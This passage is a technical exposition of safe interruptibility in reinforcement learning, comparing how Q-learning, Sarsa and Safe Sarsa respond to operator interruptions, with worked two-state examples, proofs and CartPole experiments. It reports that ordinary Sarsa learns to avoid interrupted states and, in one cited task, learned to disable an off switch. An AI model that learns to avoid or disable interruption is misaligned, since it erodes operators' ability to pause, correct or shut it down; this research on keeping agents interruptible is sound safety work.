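The drawback is that the base policy never stops making random moves. In the warehouse, with ε fixed at 0.1 and two actions in each state, the robot takes the wrong action on one step in twenty forever. The value of being outdoors is then about 9.1 instead of 10, even with no interruptions. That gap never closes, so the robot meets neither the strong nor the weak form of the 2016 definition. Åslund and colleagues accept this because they are concerned with a different threat, an adversary who falsifies the agent's observations. Their example is a self-driving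 car that always takes the best route according to traffic reports. Someone who broadcasts false reports can steer the car to a chosen spot for an ambush, which is harder if it sometimes takes another road.

An agent can still become fully greedy in the limit when θ approaches 1 quickly, but only just. If 1 − θ = c′/n and ε = c/log n, their product is cc′/(n log n), whose sum is infinite but grows very slowly. The table compares the options for an agent with four actions that is in the same state at every step, so that visits and time steps coincide. The operator requests an interruption at every step. All constants are 1, or just below 1 for Åslund and colleagues, whose theorem requires constants less than 1.

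| Schedule | ε | 1 − θ | Requests that fail in the first million | Expected trials of a given inferior action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 11, by visits | 1/√n | 1/√n | about 2,000 | 3.6 |
| Proposition 11, by time | 1/log n | 1/log n | about 78,600 | about 1,560 |
| Åslund and colleagues, with ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/n | about 14 | 0.36 |
| Greedy in the limit, fast θ | 1/log n | 1/n | about 14 | about 1 |

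If the operator interrupts every visit, θ cannot rise too fast. If 1 − θ were 1/n², the expected number of failed requests over the agent's lifetime would be about 1.6. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many requests would fail, so the agent would try some actions only finitely often, even if its base policy were completely random. To keep the agent exploring every action, the operator therefore has to accept infinitely many failed requests, though they can become increasingly rare.

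El Mhamdi and colleagues say they designed their slow exploration schedules for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. They expect that faster schedules may be enough in practice, with a less demanding operator.

El Mhamdi and colleagues study several agents learning together. In the worst case, the agents can try a new combination of actions only if all k of them escape interruption and choose at random on the same step. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the square roots of Proposition 11 with k-th roots, but the chance of such a step then falls as 1/n², which has a finite sum, so the proof needs 2k-th roots. With ten agents and c′ = 1, each agent would still ignore about half of its operator's requests on the millionth visit to a state. The logarithmic schedule works for any number of agents, because the sum of its probabilities diverges even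 when they are raised to any fixed power.

### Shutdowns and other irreversible states

All these results assume that the environment is communicating. Singh and colleagues make this assumption because a learner typically has to revisit every state many times. The assumption is still standard in reinforcement learning theory. For example, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm for communicating environments and proves that, to first order, no other algorithm loses less reward while learning.

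A permanent shutdown breaks the assumption, because the first shutdown request that takes effect ends the robot's learning and it never visits another state. No policy can be int-GLIE in such an environment. The theorems therefore cover an operator who pauses or redirects an agent and then lets it continue. They also cover a shutdown if someone always restarts the robot, because the robot can then leave the "off" state.

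Other irreversible states cause a worse problem, because the exploration the proofs require leads the agent into them. One of Orseau and Armstrong's examples of a place to interrupt a robot is a cliff edge. Suppose the operator requests an interruption on every visit to the edge, and one of the robot's four actions there is to step off. Under the visit-based schedule with both constants at 1, the robot steps off on its first visit with probability 25%, and within a million visits with probability 97%. With c′ = 0.01, the risk over a million visits drops to about 3.5%, but the robot learns correspondingly more slowly about the harmless actions at the edge. If someone can retrieve and repair the robot, it can learn from each fall. If not, and it keeps coming back to the edge, it will eventually destroy itself because it is guaranteed to try every action.

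Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why no cleverer way of exploring would solve this. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it tries an untried action, it risks permanent low reward, but if it avoids that action, it may miss permanent high reward. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that in general environments, not only finite ones, an agent sure to learn an optimal policy must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including ruinous ones.

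The definition of safe interruptibility avoids the problem by comparing the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the same history. Plaut and colleagues consider this kind of comparison a less obvious way of assuming that all errors are recoverable.

Their own remedy is to let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and the mentor shows what they would do. If the agent can also apply what it learns to similar states, and some standard assumptions hold, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even where mistakes are permanent, and the proportion of steps on which it asks falls to zero. For finite environments, they credit Kosoy (2019) with a stronger result, in which the agent can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The human then does the dangerous part of the exploration, which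 Orseau and Armstrong's schedules leave to failed interruptions and random moves.

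## Q-learning, which ignores interruptions without modification

Unlike Sarsa, Q-learning learns the right values in the warehouse despite the interruptions, and its update rule shows why. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the learner changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The agent's actual next action does not appear in the formula, so an interruption in s′ cannot change this update.

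Interruptions change how often the agent takes action a in state s, but not the distribution of the reward r and next state s′ that follow, which depends only on s and a. Many off-policy methods weight each observation by an importance ratio to correct for actions that the agent takes more or less often than the policy under evaluation would. Q-learning needs no such weights, as Peng (2026) notes in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*. Given the state and action, the reward and next state already have the right distribution, and the update uses the maximum value over next actions, whichever action the agent takes next.

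### One interrupted step

Take again the two-state environment in which the int-optimal policy fails, with a discount factor of 0.5 and interruptions that force b in s2. The optimal Q-values are:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | 1 | s2 | 2 |
| s1 | b | 0.9 | s1 | 1.9 |
| s2 | a | 1 | s2 | 2 |
| s2 | b | 0 | s1 | 1 |

Suppose the table already holds these values. The agent takes a in s1, receives 1 and arrives in s2. The best entry in s2 is 2, so the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the entry for a in s1 does not change. The interruption then forces b. Sarsa would have used the entry for b, which is 1, so its target would have been 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

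The agent also learns correctly from the forced step. Taking b in s2 gives a reward of 0 and leads to s1, so the target is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the true value of b there. The entry for a in s2 does not change.

This assumes that the learner updates the entry for the action the agent executed, not the one its base policy had picked. If the base policy picked a in s2, the interruption forced b, and the learner recorded a, the entry for a would move towards 1 instead of 2. If that happened on every visit, the learner would come to prefer b in s1, just like the int-optimal policy. If the learner records the executed action, the argument also applies to the arbitrary overrides that Langlois and Everitt study, as long as the agent still tries every action in every state.

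### The proof of Theorem 14

Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 14 that Q-learning is strongly safely interruptible under Assumption 9 if the interruptible policy is int-GLIE and θ tends to 1 in every state. To simplify the proof, they let the initiation function and the interruption policy depend only on the current state. They note that an operator whose requests depend on the past would not break the Markov property, because the operator influences the policy, not the environment.

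The proof uses the *Bellman operator* H, which takes a complete table q and returns the table of average targets:

(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. The paper's Lemma 13 omits γ from this operator, which must be a misprint, since γ appears in the update rule and in the paper's operators for Sarsa, and the proof fails without it. In the two-state environment, taking a in s2 gives a reward of 1 and stays in s2. Without γ, the best entry in s2 would have to be at least 1 larger than itself, so no table could satisfy the equation.

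Discounting by γ makes the operator H a *contraction*. If two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their maxima in any state also differ by at most d, so after one application of H the tables differ by at most γd. Exactly one table, Q*, therefore satisfies Q* = HQ*, and it contains the optimal Q-values. In the two-state environment, a table of zeros has a largest error of 2, and applying H repeatedly reduces that error to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25.

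Neither θ nor the initiation function nor the interruption policy appears in H, so Q* is the same table whatever the operator does.

A learner cannot apply H directly, because it sees one random next state at a time and updates one entry at a time. Lemma 12, which Orseau and Armstrong take from earlier work, covers this difference. Write Δ for an entry's error, Q − Q*. Each update to the entry has the form

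Δ ← (1 − α) Δ + αF

where F is the error of the target. The lemma states that all errors go to zero with probability 1 if four conditions hold:

- The table is finite.
- The learning rates satisfy the two conditions in Assumption 9.
- The average of F is at most γ times the largest error in the table, plus a term that vanishes over time.
- The variance of F is at most a constant times (1 + the largest error)².

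For Q-learning, the third condition is just the contraction property, with no extra term. The fourth holds because the rewards are bounded.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), which concerns agents that try to reach a goal, gives the argument behind such lemmas step by step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, from some time on, every error is below 1. The average error of each new target is then at most 0.9, so repeated updates pull every entry towards that range. The noise in the targets averages out because the squared learning rates have a finite sum. After some finite time, every error is below, say, 0.92, where the extra 0.02 allows for leftover noise. The same reasoning applies again starting from 0.92, and 28 such rounds reduce the bound tenfold.

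A round cannot finish until every entry has had enough updates, so one rarely tried action can delay the whole table. The lemma gives no limit on how long a round takes.

Under an int-GLIE policy, Q-learning's estimates converge to Q*, and the base policy becomes greedy with respect to them. A greedy policy is optimal once every error is less than half the gap in value between the best action and the next best. In s1 that gap is 0.1, so errors below 0.05 are enough. The value of the base policy therefore approaches the optimal value along the interrupted history. Since θ also tends to 1, this meets the definition of safe interruptibility.

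### What interruptions still change

Interruptions still determine which entries the learner updates and how often, and so they affect what the agent does at any finite time.

Suppose that the table started at zero and every interruption request in s2 has taken effect. The entry for a in s2 is still 0, and the other entries have settled at 0.9 for b in s2, 1.45 for a in s1 and 1.8 for b in s1. In s1, the agent therefore prefers b, which is also the action under the int-optimal policy. With a learning rate of 1/n, it has to take a in s2 three times before the target for a in s1 rises above 1.8. If θ is now 0.9 and ε is 0.1, those three tries take about 4,600 steps on average, compared with about 420 if the interruptions stop. Until then, the agent mostly stays in s1 and seems to be avoiding the operator.

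Recent work gives general bounds on this delay for agents with a fixed training policy. Peng proves that the number of steps needed to bring every entry within a given accuracy of its true value is at most about

H⁴/(μ × accuracy²) + h

up to constants and logarithmic factors, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the table starts at zero. H now stands for 1/(1 − γ), and μ is the long-run share of steps on which the agent takes the rarest combination of state and action. The last term, h, is the longest average time to get from one combination to another when the agent's history runs backwards.

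Interruptions affect this bound through μ and h. Suppose the base policy in the two-state environment chooses at random. Without interruptions, each of the four combinations occurs on a quarter of the steps, so μ = 0.25. If the operator requests an interruption on every visit to s2 and θ is fixed at 0.99, the agent takes a in s2 on about one step in 600. For an accuracy of 0.05, the main term grows from about 26,000 steps to 3.8 million, while h adds about 600. These figures leave out the constants, and the bound covers much noisier environments than this one, so the ratio between them is more informative than their size.

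According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of table entries takes the place of 1/μ when a learner can update every entry equally often. By that measure, heavy interruption makes this four-entry table about as hard to learn as a 600-entry table whose entries are updated equally often.

Peng also proves a lower bound that holds for any learning rates, because no learning rate can correct an entry the learner has never updated.

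These bounds do not give a rate for Theorem 14, because as ε falls to 0 and θ rises to 1, the share of the rarest combination can shrink to zero, which makes the bounds grow without limit.

### The learning rate and a computer-checked proof

Many classical proofs give each table entry its own learning rate, which decreases as that entry receives more updates. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, notes that practitioners rarely do this and usually use one learning rate for the whole table, which decreases over time.

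A shared learning rate can break the theorem for an interrupted agent. Under the visit-based schedule with both constants set to 1, in a state with four actions where the operator always requests an interruption, the chance of trying an inferior-looking action on the n-th visit is 1/(4n). If the shared learning rate is 1/(t + 2)^0.8, the learning rates on the steps when the agent tries that action add up to at most about a third, on average, over its lifetime. Assumption 9 requires this sum to be infinite. The agent still tries the action infinitely often, but the later updates are so small that they may never correct a wrong initial estimate. A separate counter for each entry avoids the problem. In a state the agent occupies at every step, the time-based schedule also avoids it, because the chance of trying the action falls much more slowly, but the schedule does not help if the shared learning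 rate is 1/t.

Zhang's paper contains the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges with probability 1 when it learns from a single continuous run. Zhang wrote it in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step. The theorem uses the correct Bellman operator, with γ, and a shared learning rate of 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. The training policy must stay fixed. Under it, every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and visits to the pairs must not follow a fixed cycle.

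An interruptible policy meets these requirements if the base policy always chooses actions at random and θ stays constant at a value such as 0.99. For the two-state environment, the theorem then confirms that the estimates converge to the uninterrupted optimal Q-values, even though the operator overrides nearly every action in s2. It does not confirm Theorem 14, where the base policy follows the changing estimates and θ keeps rising. Zhang expects that handling policies that change during learning will require major additions to the framework.

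Outside Lean, *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gets closer to the interrupted case by proving a convergence rate for table-based Q-learning when the policy changes with the estimates. In the policy it studies, an action's probability rises smoothly with its Q-value, and there is always a fixed chance of a random action. A constant θ below 1 preserves both features, so the proof should apply with interruptions too. If θ rises to 1, the fixed chance of a random action disappears wherever the operator always interrupts.

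### Without a lookup table

Theorem 14 assumes that each state-action pair has its own stored estimate. Large problems have too many pairs for that, so most practical agents compute their estimates from a smaller set of shared parameters, often with a neural network. Updating the estimate for one pair then changes the estimates for others.

Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, analyse the simplest version, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of features. When learning settles, the parameters satisfy an equation of the form

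Φᵀ D (average target − estimate) = 0

where Φ lists the features of each combination and D contains the share of steps spent on each one. For a lookup table, Φ is the identity matrix. The equation then has a separate line for each entry, each line can be divided by its share of steps, and D drops out. With shared parameters, D stays in and determines which errors count most. Interruptions change D, so they can change what the agent learns in the end, not only how fast it learns.

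Suppose a warehouse robot cannot tell its north door from its south door. Driving out earns 10 at the north door and 4 at the south door, staying in earns 6 at either, and each decision ends the episode. The robot visits both doors equally often and explores at random. Its single estimate for driving out settles at the average, 7, so it prefers to drive out. If an operator overrides 90% of its choices at the north door and makes it stay in, most of its experience of driving out comes from the south door. The estimate falls to (0.1 × 10 + 4)/1.1, or about 4.5, and the robot prefers to stay in at both doors. As the interruption probability θ approaches 1, the estimate approaches 4, so more reliable interruption makes the bias worse. This bias arises even though every update is correct and ignores the interruption, as the proof for lookup tables requires.

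Q-learning can settle on a wrong outcome even when its features can represent the true Q-values exactly. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, constructed an environment with two states and two actions, and chose two such features. When the agent's choices were close to greedy, learning had a second stable outcome with a worse policy. In 500 runs from the same starting point, which they picked so that both outcomes would occur, about half the runs ended at each. When the agent acted completely at random, only the correct outcome remained. Theorem 14 requires the base policy to become greedy, and in this environment the wrong outcome exists when the policy is close to greedy.

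But random exploration does not always solve the problem. In another of Mehta and Meyn's examples, with a single feature, a fixed random policy could leave the learning equation with no solution or make learning unstable. Lim and Lee describe a case in which the only solution gives a suboptimal policy when ε is below about 0.1. Above that, a solution with the optimal policy appears, but it is unstable, so Q-learning cannot converge to it. Interruptions change the agent's mix of actions much as a change in ε does, so they could also add or remove solutions, though none of these papers studies interruptions.

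Learning can also fail when no operator interrupts the agent. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example with one state, one action and no reward, where the correct value is 0. With a feature of size 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, each update multiplies the parameter by −4. With a learning rate below 0.2, the parameter would converge to 0.

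A weaker guarantee still holds with shared parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a suitable exploration policy, the average squared size of the parameters eventually falls below a fixed bound. This prevents the estimates from growing without limit, but it does not imply that the policy approaches the optimal one, which safe interruptibility requires.

### Möhn's cart-pole experiments

Richard Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* (2017), an early attempt to test interruptibility in practice, also used shared parameters. It trained both methods on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In the interrupted version, the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre. Each configuration had 156 training rounds of 200 episodes, with at most 500 steps per episode and ε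 fixed at 0.1.

Möhn tested whether interruptions pushed the cart to the left, away from the line. The original report claimed that interrupted Q-learning spent two to three times as many steps on the left as uninterrupted Q-learning. For Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each update over recent steps, the reported figure was four to six times.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out a flaw in the counting. Möhn, posting as rmoehn, explained that an uninterrupted cart could cross the line and come back, and the steps after its return still counted. An interrupted cart could not come back, because its episode was over. Two agents that behaved identically up to the line would therefore have produced different counts, and the interrupted one would have seemed to lean further left. At Patrick LaVictoire's suggestion, Möhn stopped counting at the first crossing in both cases. After that, it was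 no longer obvious that interruptions pushed the cart to the left. In the five runs with listed results, interrupted Q-learning leaned further left in four and further right in one.

Möhn's revised report used ten times as much data and gave these positions, where negative numbers are left of the centre:

| Method | Mean, uninterrupted | Mean, interrupted | Standard deviation, uninterrupted | Standard deviation, interrupted |
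|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.485 | 0.394 |
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.450 | 0.374 |

Both carts stayed slightly further left when interrupted, and the shift was a little larger for Q-learning than for Sarsa(λ). The shift was small compared with the spread of positions, and the distributions took a very long time to stabilise. Möhn drew almost no conclusions, asking whether the data were stable enough to support any and whether the uninterrupted runs were a fair baseline even after the correction.

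Even a clear shift for Q-learning would not have contradicted Theorem 14. Besides using shared parameters and a fixed ε, the experiment used a kind of interruption that the theorem does not cover. Crossing the line ended the episode and cut off all later reward, so the interruption was part of the environment, like the rain in the first version of the warehouse. A Q-learner should learn to avoid such an interruption. Möhn's list of further experiments included the scheme the theorem does cover, in which the agent switches to an interruption policy while θ rises and ε falls.

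## Sarsa, which learns to avoid interruptions, and its corrected version

Sarsa takes its name from the five items in each update: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in s′ and takes action a′ there, the learner changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in s′ where Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′), so their updates are identical when a′ is the greedy action. They differ when the agent makes a random move in s′ or when the operator forces an action there. Random moves become rarer as ε falls, but forced actions become more common as θ rises, so interruptions still affect Sarsa's Q-values after the effect of exploration has faded.

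### Why uninterrupted Sarsa finds the optimal policy

Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa reaches the optimal Q-values if it follows a GLIE policy and nobody interrupts it. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) still called this the best result on how Sarsa learns to act with a lookup table.

The proof writes Sarsa's target as Q-learning's target plus an extra term:

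γ [Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, ·)]

This term is zero if a′ is greedy and negative otherwise. For an ε-greedy agent, its average is −γε times the gap between the best and mean Q-values in s′. In the two-state environment, a is worth 2 in s2 and b is worth 1, so the gap is 0.5. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, random moves lower the average target for a in s1 by only 0.025.

The term vanishes as ε falls to zero, provided that the Q-values stay bounded. Singh and colleagues show that they do by comparing Sarsa with two other learners that update the same entries in the same order. One always uses the highest next Q-value and the other always uses the lowest, so Sarsa's estimates stay between theirs. Lemma 12, the convergence lemma used in the Q-learning proof, allows for such a vanishing term, so Sarsa converges to the same table as Q-learning.

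If ε stays fixed, Sarsa instead learns the best policy for an agent that will keep making random moves. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with a dangerous action in one state. Without random moves, the best choice in a neighbouring state leads towards the danger and is worth 75.8, against 74.9 for the alternative. If half of all moves are random, the agent will sometimes take the dangerous action by accident, so the alternative becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. An operator who keeps forcing actions affects Sarsa much as continued random moves do.

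### What Sarsa learns under interruption

In the two-state environment, the operator requests an interruption on every visit to s2 and forces b. When θ is 1 and the table holds the optimal values, the extra term in the target for a in s1 is 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. More learning does not shrink this term, so the table must converge to values other than the optimal ones.

Orseau and Armstrong find out where by putting the interruptions into the Bellman operator. Once the base policy is greedy, the table that this operator leaves unchanged satisfies

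Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[θ I(s′) × (average of Q(s′, ·) under π_INT) + (1 − θ I(s′)) × max Q(s′, ·)]

Unlike the equation for Q-learning, this one contains θ, the initiation function and the interruption policy.

Lemma 16 states that the operator is a contraction, apart from a term that vanishes as ε falls. The proof follows the one for Q-learning, with the added step that if two tables differ by at most some amount in every entry, their averages under the interruption policy also differ by at most that amount. The published proof omits the fact that θ changes during learning, which moves the solution. But the solution settles as θ tends to 1, so this movement adds only another vanishing term.

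The equation is also the ordinary optimality equation for a slightly different environment, in which the agent's choice in s′ takes effect only with probability 1 − θ I(s′). Sarsa therefore learns the int-optimal policy, which collects the most reward if the interruptions continue.

Theorem 15 states that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense. The proof uses the two-state environment. With θ = 1, the value of being in s2 is the value of b there, because the operator always forces b. If b is the better action in s1, the four entries satisfy:

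- b in s1: 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8
- b in s2: 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9
- a in s1: 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45
- a in s2: 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45

Since 1.8 is more than 1.45, b is the better action in s1, so the solution is consistent. The next table shows how the values in s1 change with θ once the agent stops making random moves.

| θ | Value of a in s1 | Value of b in s1 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.9 | a |
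| 0.2 | 1.818 | 1.809 | a |
| 0.5 | 1.633 | 1.8 | b |
| 0.9 | 1.479 | 1.8 | b |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.8 | b |

In the limit, the agent stays in s1, as it would under the int-optimal policy. It enters s2 only through increasingly rare random moves, and the operator soon sends it back. The average shortfall therefore tends to 0.2 for every sequence of θ that rises to 1.

A Q-learner that has not yet tried a in s2 can hold the same two values in s1, but trying a there a few times corrects them. This does not correct Sarsa's values, because taking a in s2 leaves the agent in s2, where the operator almost always forces b next. The target is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 again. Sarsa's estimate for a is accurate for an agent whose operator will keep interrupting, rather than a mistake caused by too little experience.

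Theorem 15 allows for cases where interruptions leave Sarsa's behaviour unchanged. If b gave a reward of 0.6 in s1 instead of 0.9, Sarsa would learn values of about 1.33 for a and 1.27 for b. Both values would be too low, but the agent would still choose a.

Sarsa also recovers eventually if the operator stops interrupting for good and the agent keeps exploring, because the theorem for uninterrupted Sarsa holds from any starting table. But recovery can be slow. Suppose the learning rate is 1/n and the entry for a in s1 is the average of 100 targets of 1.45. Even if every later target is 2, it takes about 175 of them to raise the entry to 1.8. Until then, the agent takes a in s1 only when it makes a random move.

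### Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong's correction changes where the next action in the target comes from. The update looks the same,

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

but the learner now draws a′ from the base policy in s′. The agent may execute a different action there. They call this version Safe Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt call it "Virtual Sarsa", and call ordinary Sarsa "Empirical Sarsa".

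Suppose the table holds the optimal values, and the operator forces b in s2 just after the agent takes a in s1. Ordinary Sarsa's target is then 1.5. If the base policy picks a in s2, Safe Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the entry for a in s1 does not change.

As with Q-learning, the agent still learns from the forced action and must update the entry for the action it executed. Only the next action in the target is hypothetical.

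There are two ways to program the corrected version of Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt's version samples a new action from the base policy at every update. Åslund and colleagues describe a learner that behaves like ordinary Sarsa on uninterrupted steps and, on interrupted ones, updates as if nobody had intervened. Both methods give the same average target in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, because whether an interruption takes effect does not depend on which action the base policy picked.

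### The proof of Theorem 17

Theorem 17 states that Safe Sarsa is strongly safely interruptible under Assumption 9 if its policy is int-GLIE. As with Q-learning, θ also has to tend to 1. The Bellman operator is now

(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[average of q(s′, ·) under the base policy]

The interruption scheme no longer affects this operator, because the reward and next state depend only on s and a, and the draw of a′ depends only on s′ and the base policy. The operator is the same as for uninterrupted Sarsa, so the earlier argument applies. The extra term in the target vanishes as the base policy becomes greedy. The estimates also stay bounded, since the comparison with the highest and lowest next Q-values works for any choice of a′.

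The int-GLIE condition ensures the necessary exploration, so the Q-table converges to the optimal Q-values by Lemma 12. The rest of the proof is the same as for Q-learning.

The table below shows the results of applying each operator repeatedly in the two-state environment, with θ = 1 and no random moves. Ordinary Sarsa starts from the optimal values, and Safe Sarsa starts from the values ordinary Sarsa converges to. In each round, every entry is replaced with its average target.

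| Round | Ordinary Sarsa: a in s1 | Ordinary Sarsa: b in s1 | Safe Sarsa: a in s1 | Safe Sarsa: b in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.725 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.863 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.475 | 1.825 | 1.931 | 1.831 |
| Limit | 1.45 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 |

Ordinary Sarsa starts with a perfect table but loses the correct preference after one round. Safe Sarsa regains it after two. A real learner needs far longer for each round because it must wait for enough failed interruptions to update the entry for a in s2.

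Orseau and Armstrong only sketch the proof. Åslund and colleagues give a fuller one, which also covers some base policies that never become fully greedy. Langlois and Everitt extend the result to arbitrary overrides, as long as the agent still tries everything infinitely often.

Langlois and Everitt derive their result from a broader theorem that allows almost any rule for choosing the next action in the target. A greedy rule gives Q-learning, the base policy gives Safe Sarsa, and the executed action gives ordinary Sarsa. The theorem is too broad as stated. It implies that each such rule has at most one solution, but Åslund and colleagues point out that Boltzmann exploration, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value, can have two. The error is in a step that evaluates the solution using actions chosen from the current estimates, although the solution's equation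 uses actions chosen from the solution. The result still holds for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, because changing every entry by at most d cannot change the maximum by more than d.

### What Safe Sarsa needs, and why one might use it

Safe Sarsa needs access to the base policy at every update. This is easy for an ε-greedy agent with a lookup table, because the table and ε determine the policy. It is harder if the learner receives only a record of states, executed actions and rewards from another controller. That record is enough for Q-learning, but a Safe Sarsa learner would also need the action the base policy would have chosen in each new state, including states where someone else was in control.

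With fresh draws, the learner does not need θ or the interruption policy, or a signal that an interruption has occurred. The version that reuses executed actions needs that signal so that it can replace the forced ones.

Q-learning is already safely interruptible, so the reason to use Safe Sarsa is to keep Sarsa's sensitivity to the agent's own random moves. With ε fixed at 0.1, Safe Sarsa's values in s1 settle at about 1.95 for a and 1.87 for b, slightly below the optimal 2 and 1.9, however often the operator interrupts. On the grid with the cliff, it would still favour the path farther from the edge while it explores. Another advantage, mentioned by Langlois and Everitt, is that the update does not have to search for the action with the highest Q-value.

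This caution can be excessive. If an operator reliably pulls a robot back from a cliff edge, the robot rarely falls. But Safe Sarsa updates its estimates using a next action drawn from the base policy, so its estimates for moving to the edge include random falls that the operator would have prevented.

Langlois and Everitt class Safe Sarsa as on-policy because a′ comes from the agent's current policy. But the agent follows the interruptible policy while the update evaluates the base policy, so the method is off-policy with respect to interruptions. In their version of a task with an off switch, ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, but Safe Sarsa did not.

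### A test that needs no convergence proof

El Mhamdi and colleagues offer a quicker way to tell the two updates apart. They call a learning rule *neutral* if it meets two conditions:

- The update formula does not depend on θ.
- Given the state, the action and the current Q-values, the data that go into the update do not depend on θ.

Both versions of Sarsa meet the first condition, since θ does not appear in either formula. The second separates them. Suppose the agent has just taken a in s1, and a also has the highest estimate in s2:

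| Method | Data used in the update | Chance that the target uses b in s2 | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reward, next state | 0 | Yes |
| Sarsa | Reward, next state, executed next action | θ + (1 − θ)ε/2 | No |
| Safe Sarsa | Reward, next state, draw from the base policy | ε/2 | Yes |

A Q-learner also fails the test if it records the base policy's choice instead of the forced action. The next state, given the recorded action, would then depend on how often interruptions take effect, so the rule would fail the second condition.

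El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a single agent with a neutral rule and enough exploration meets their own definition of safe interruptibility. Such an agent does not necessarily meet Orseau and Armstrong's definition, because a neutral rule does not have to learn anything useful. For example, a rule that never changes any entry is neutral. Testing for neutrality can establish that interruptions do not distort individual updates, but showing that the agent ends up with the optimal policy still takes a proof like that of Theorem 17.

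### Spreading credit over many steps

One-step methods pass information back slowly. If a robot receives a reward only at the end of a corridor, the first update changes only the entry for the last step, and earlier entries have to wait for later passes. Sarsa(λ) speeds this up. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes it, the learner computes the usual one-step error,

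δ = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and uses it to correct all recently used entries, not just the latest. Each entry has a *trace*, which rises when the agent uses that entry and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. With γ and λ both at 0.9, an action taken ten steps ago still receives about 12% of the correction. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary Sarsa.

Drawing one action from the base policy is not enough to make such a method safe. Consider a target that covers two steps. In the two-state environment, the agent takes a in s1 and receives 1. The operator then forces b in s2, which earns 0 and returns the agent to s1. If the learner draws only the following action from the base policy, and the table is correct, the target for a in s1 is

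1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5

The correct value is 2, and b is worth 1.9. The target already contains the consequences of the forced action, so the hypothetical action comes too late to remove them. Longer targets can contain more forced actions, and Sarsa(λ) effectively averages over targets of every length.

Åslund and colleagues left a safe version of Sarsa(λ) as an open problem in 2018. They suggested starting with tasks of limited length, where a learner could erase the effects of interrupted trials from its table. But erasing whole trials can itself introduce bias. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0, and the operator interrupts 90% of the trials that reach the first room. Ignoring discounting, the action is worth 5. Only one in eleven of the remaining trials reaches the first room, however, so the learner would estimate the action's value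 at about 0.9.

Another approach keeps all the data and draws a′ from the base policy in every one-step error. The correct table is then still a solution, because each one-step error averages zero at that table, whether or not the operator forced the action. However, learning may not converge to it. *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan et al., 2016) studies corrections of this kind for off-policy learning in general and proves convergence under conditions that link λ, the discount factor and the distance between the policy the agent follows and the one it evaluates.

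For a fixed base policy, one can check that the largest error shrinks in every round if

λ < (1 − γ)/(γd)

Here d is the sum of the absolute changes that interruptions make to the action probabilities, in the state where that sum is largest. If the operator always forces an action that the base policy never takes, d is 2. With γ = 0.9, λ then has to be below about 0.06, which removes most of the benefit of traces. Larger values of λ may still work in a particular environment, but this bound does not guarantee it.

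A simpler option is to reset all traces to zero whenever the operator forces an action. Just before the reset, the learner updates the earlier entries with an error that uses the base policy's choice in the interrupted state. The traces then cannot carry later rewards back to entries from before the interruption, so for a fixed base policy the solution is correct for any λ. The learner needs a signal that an interruption has taken effect. If the operator intervenes at nearly every step, the method reduces to one-step Safe Sarsa.

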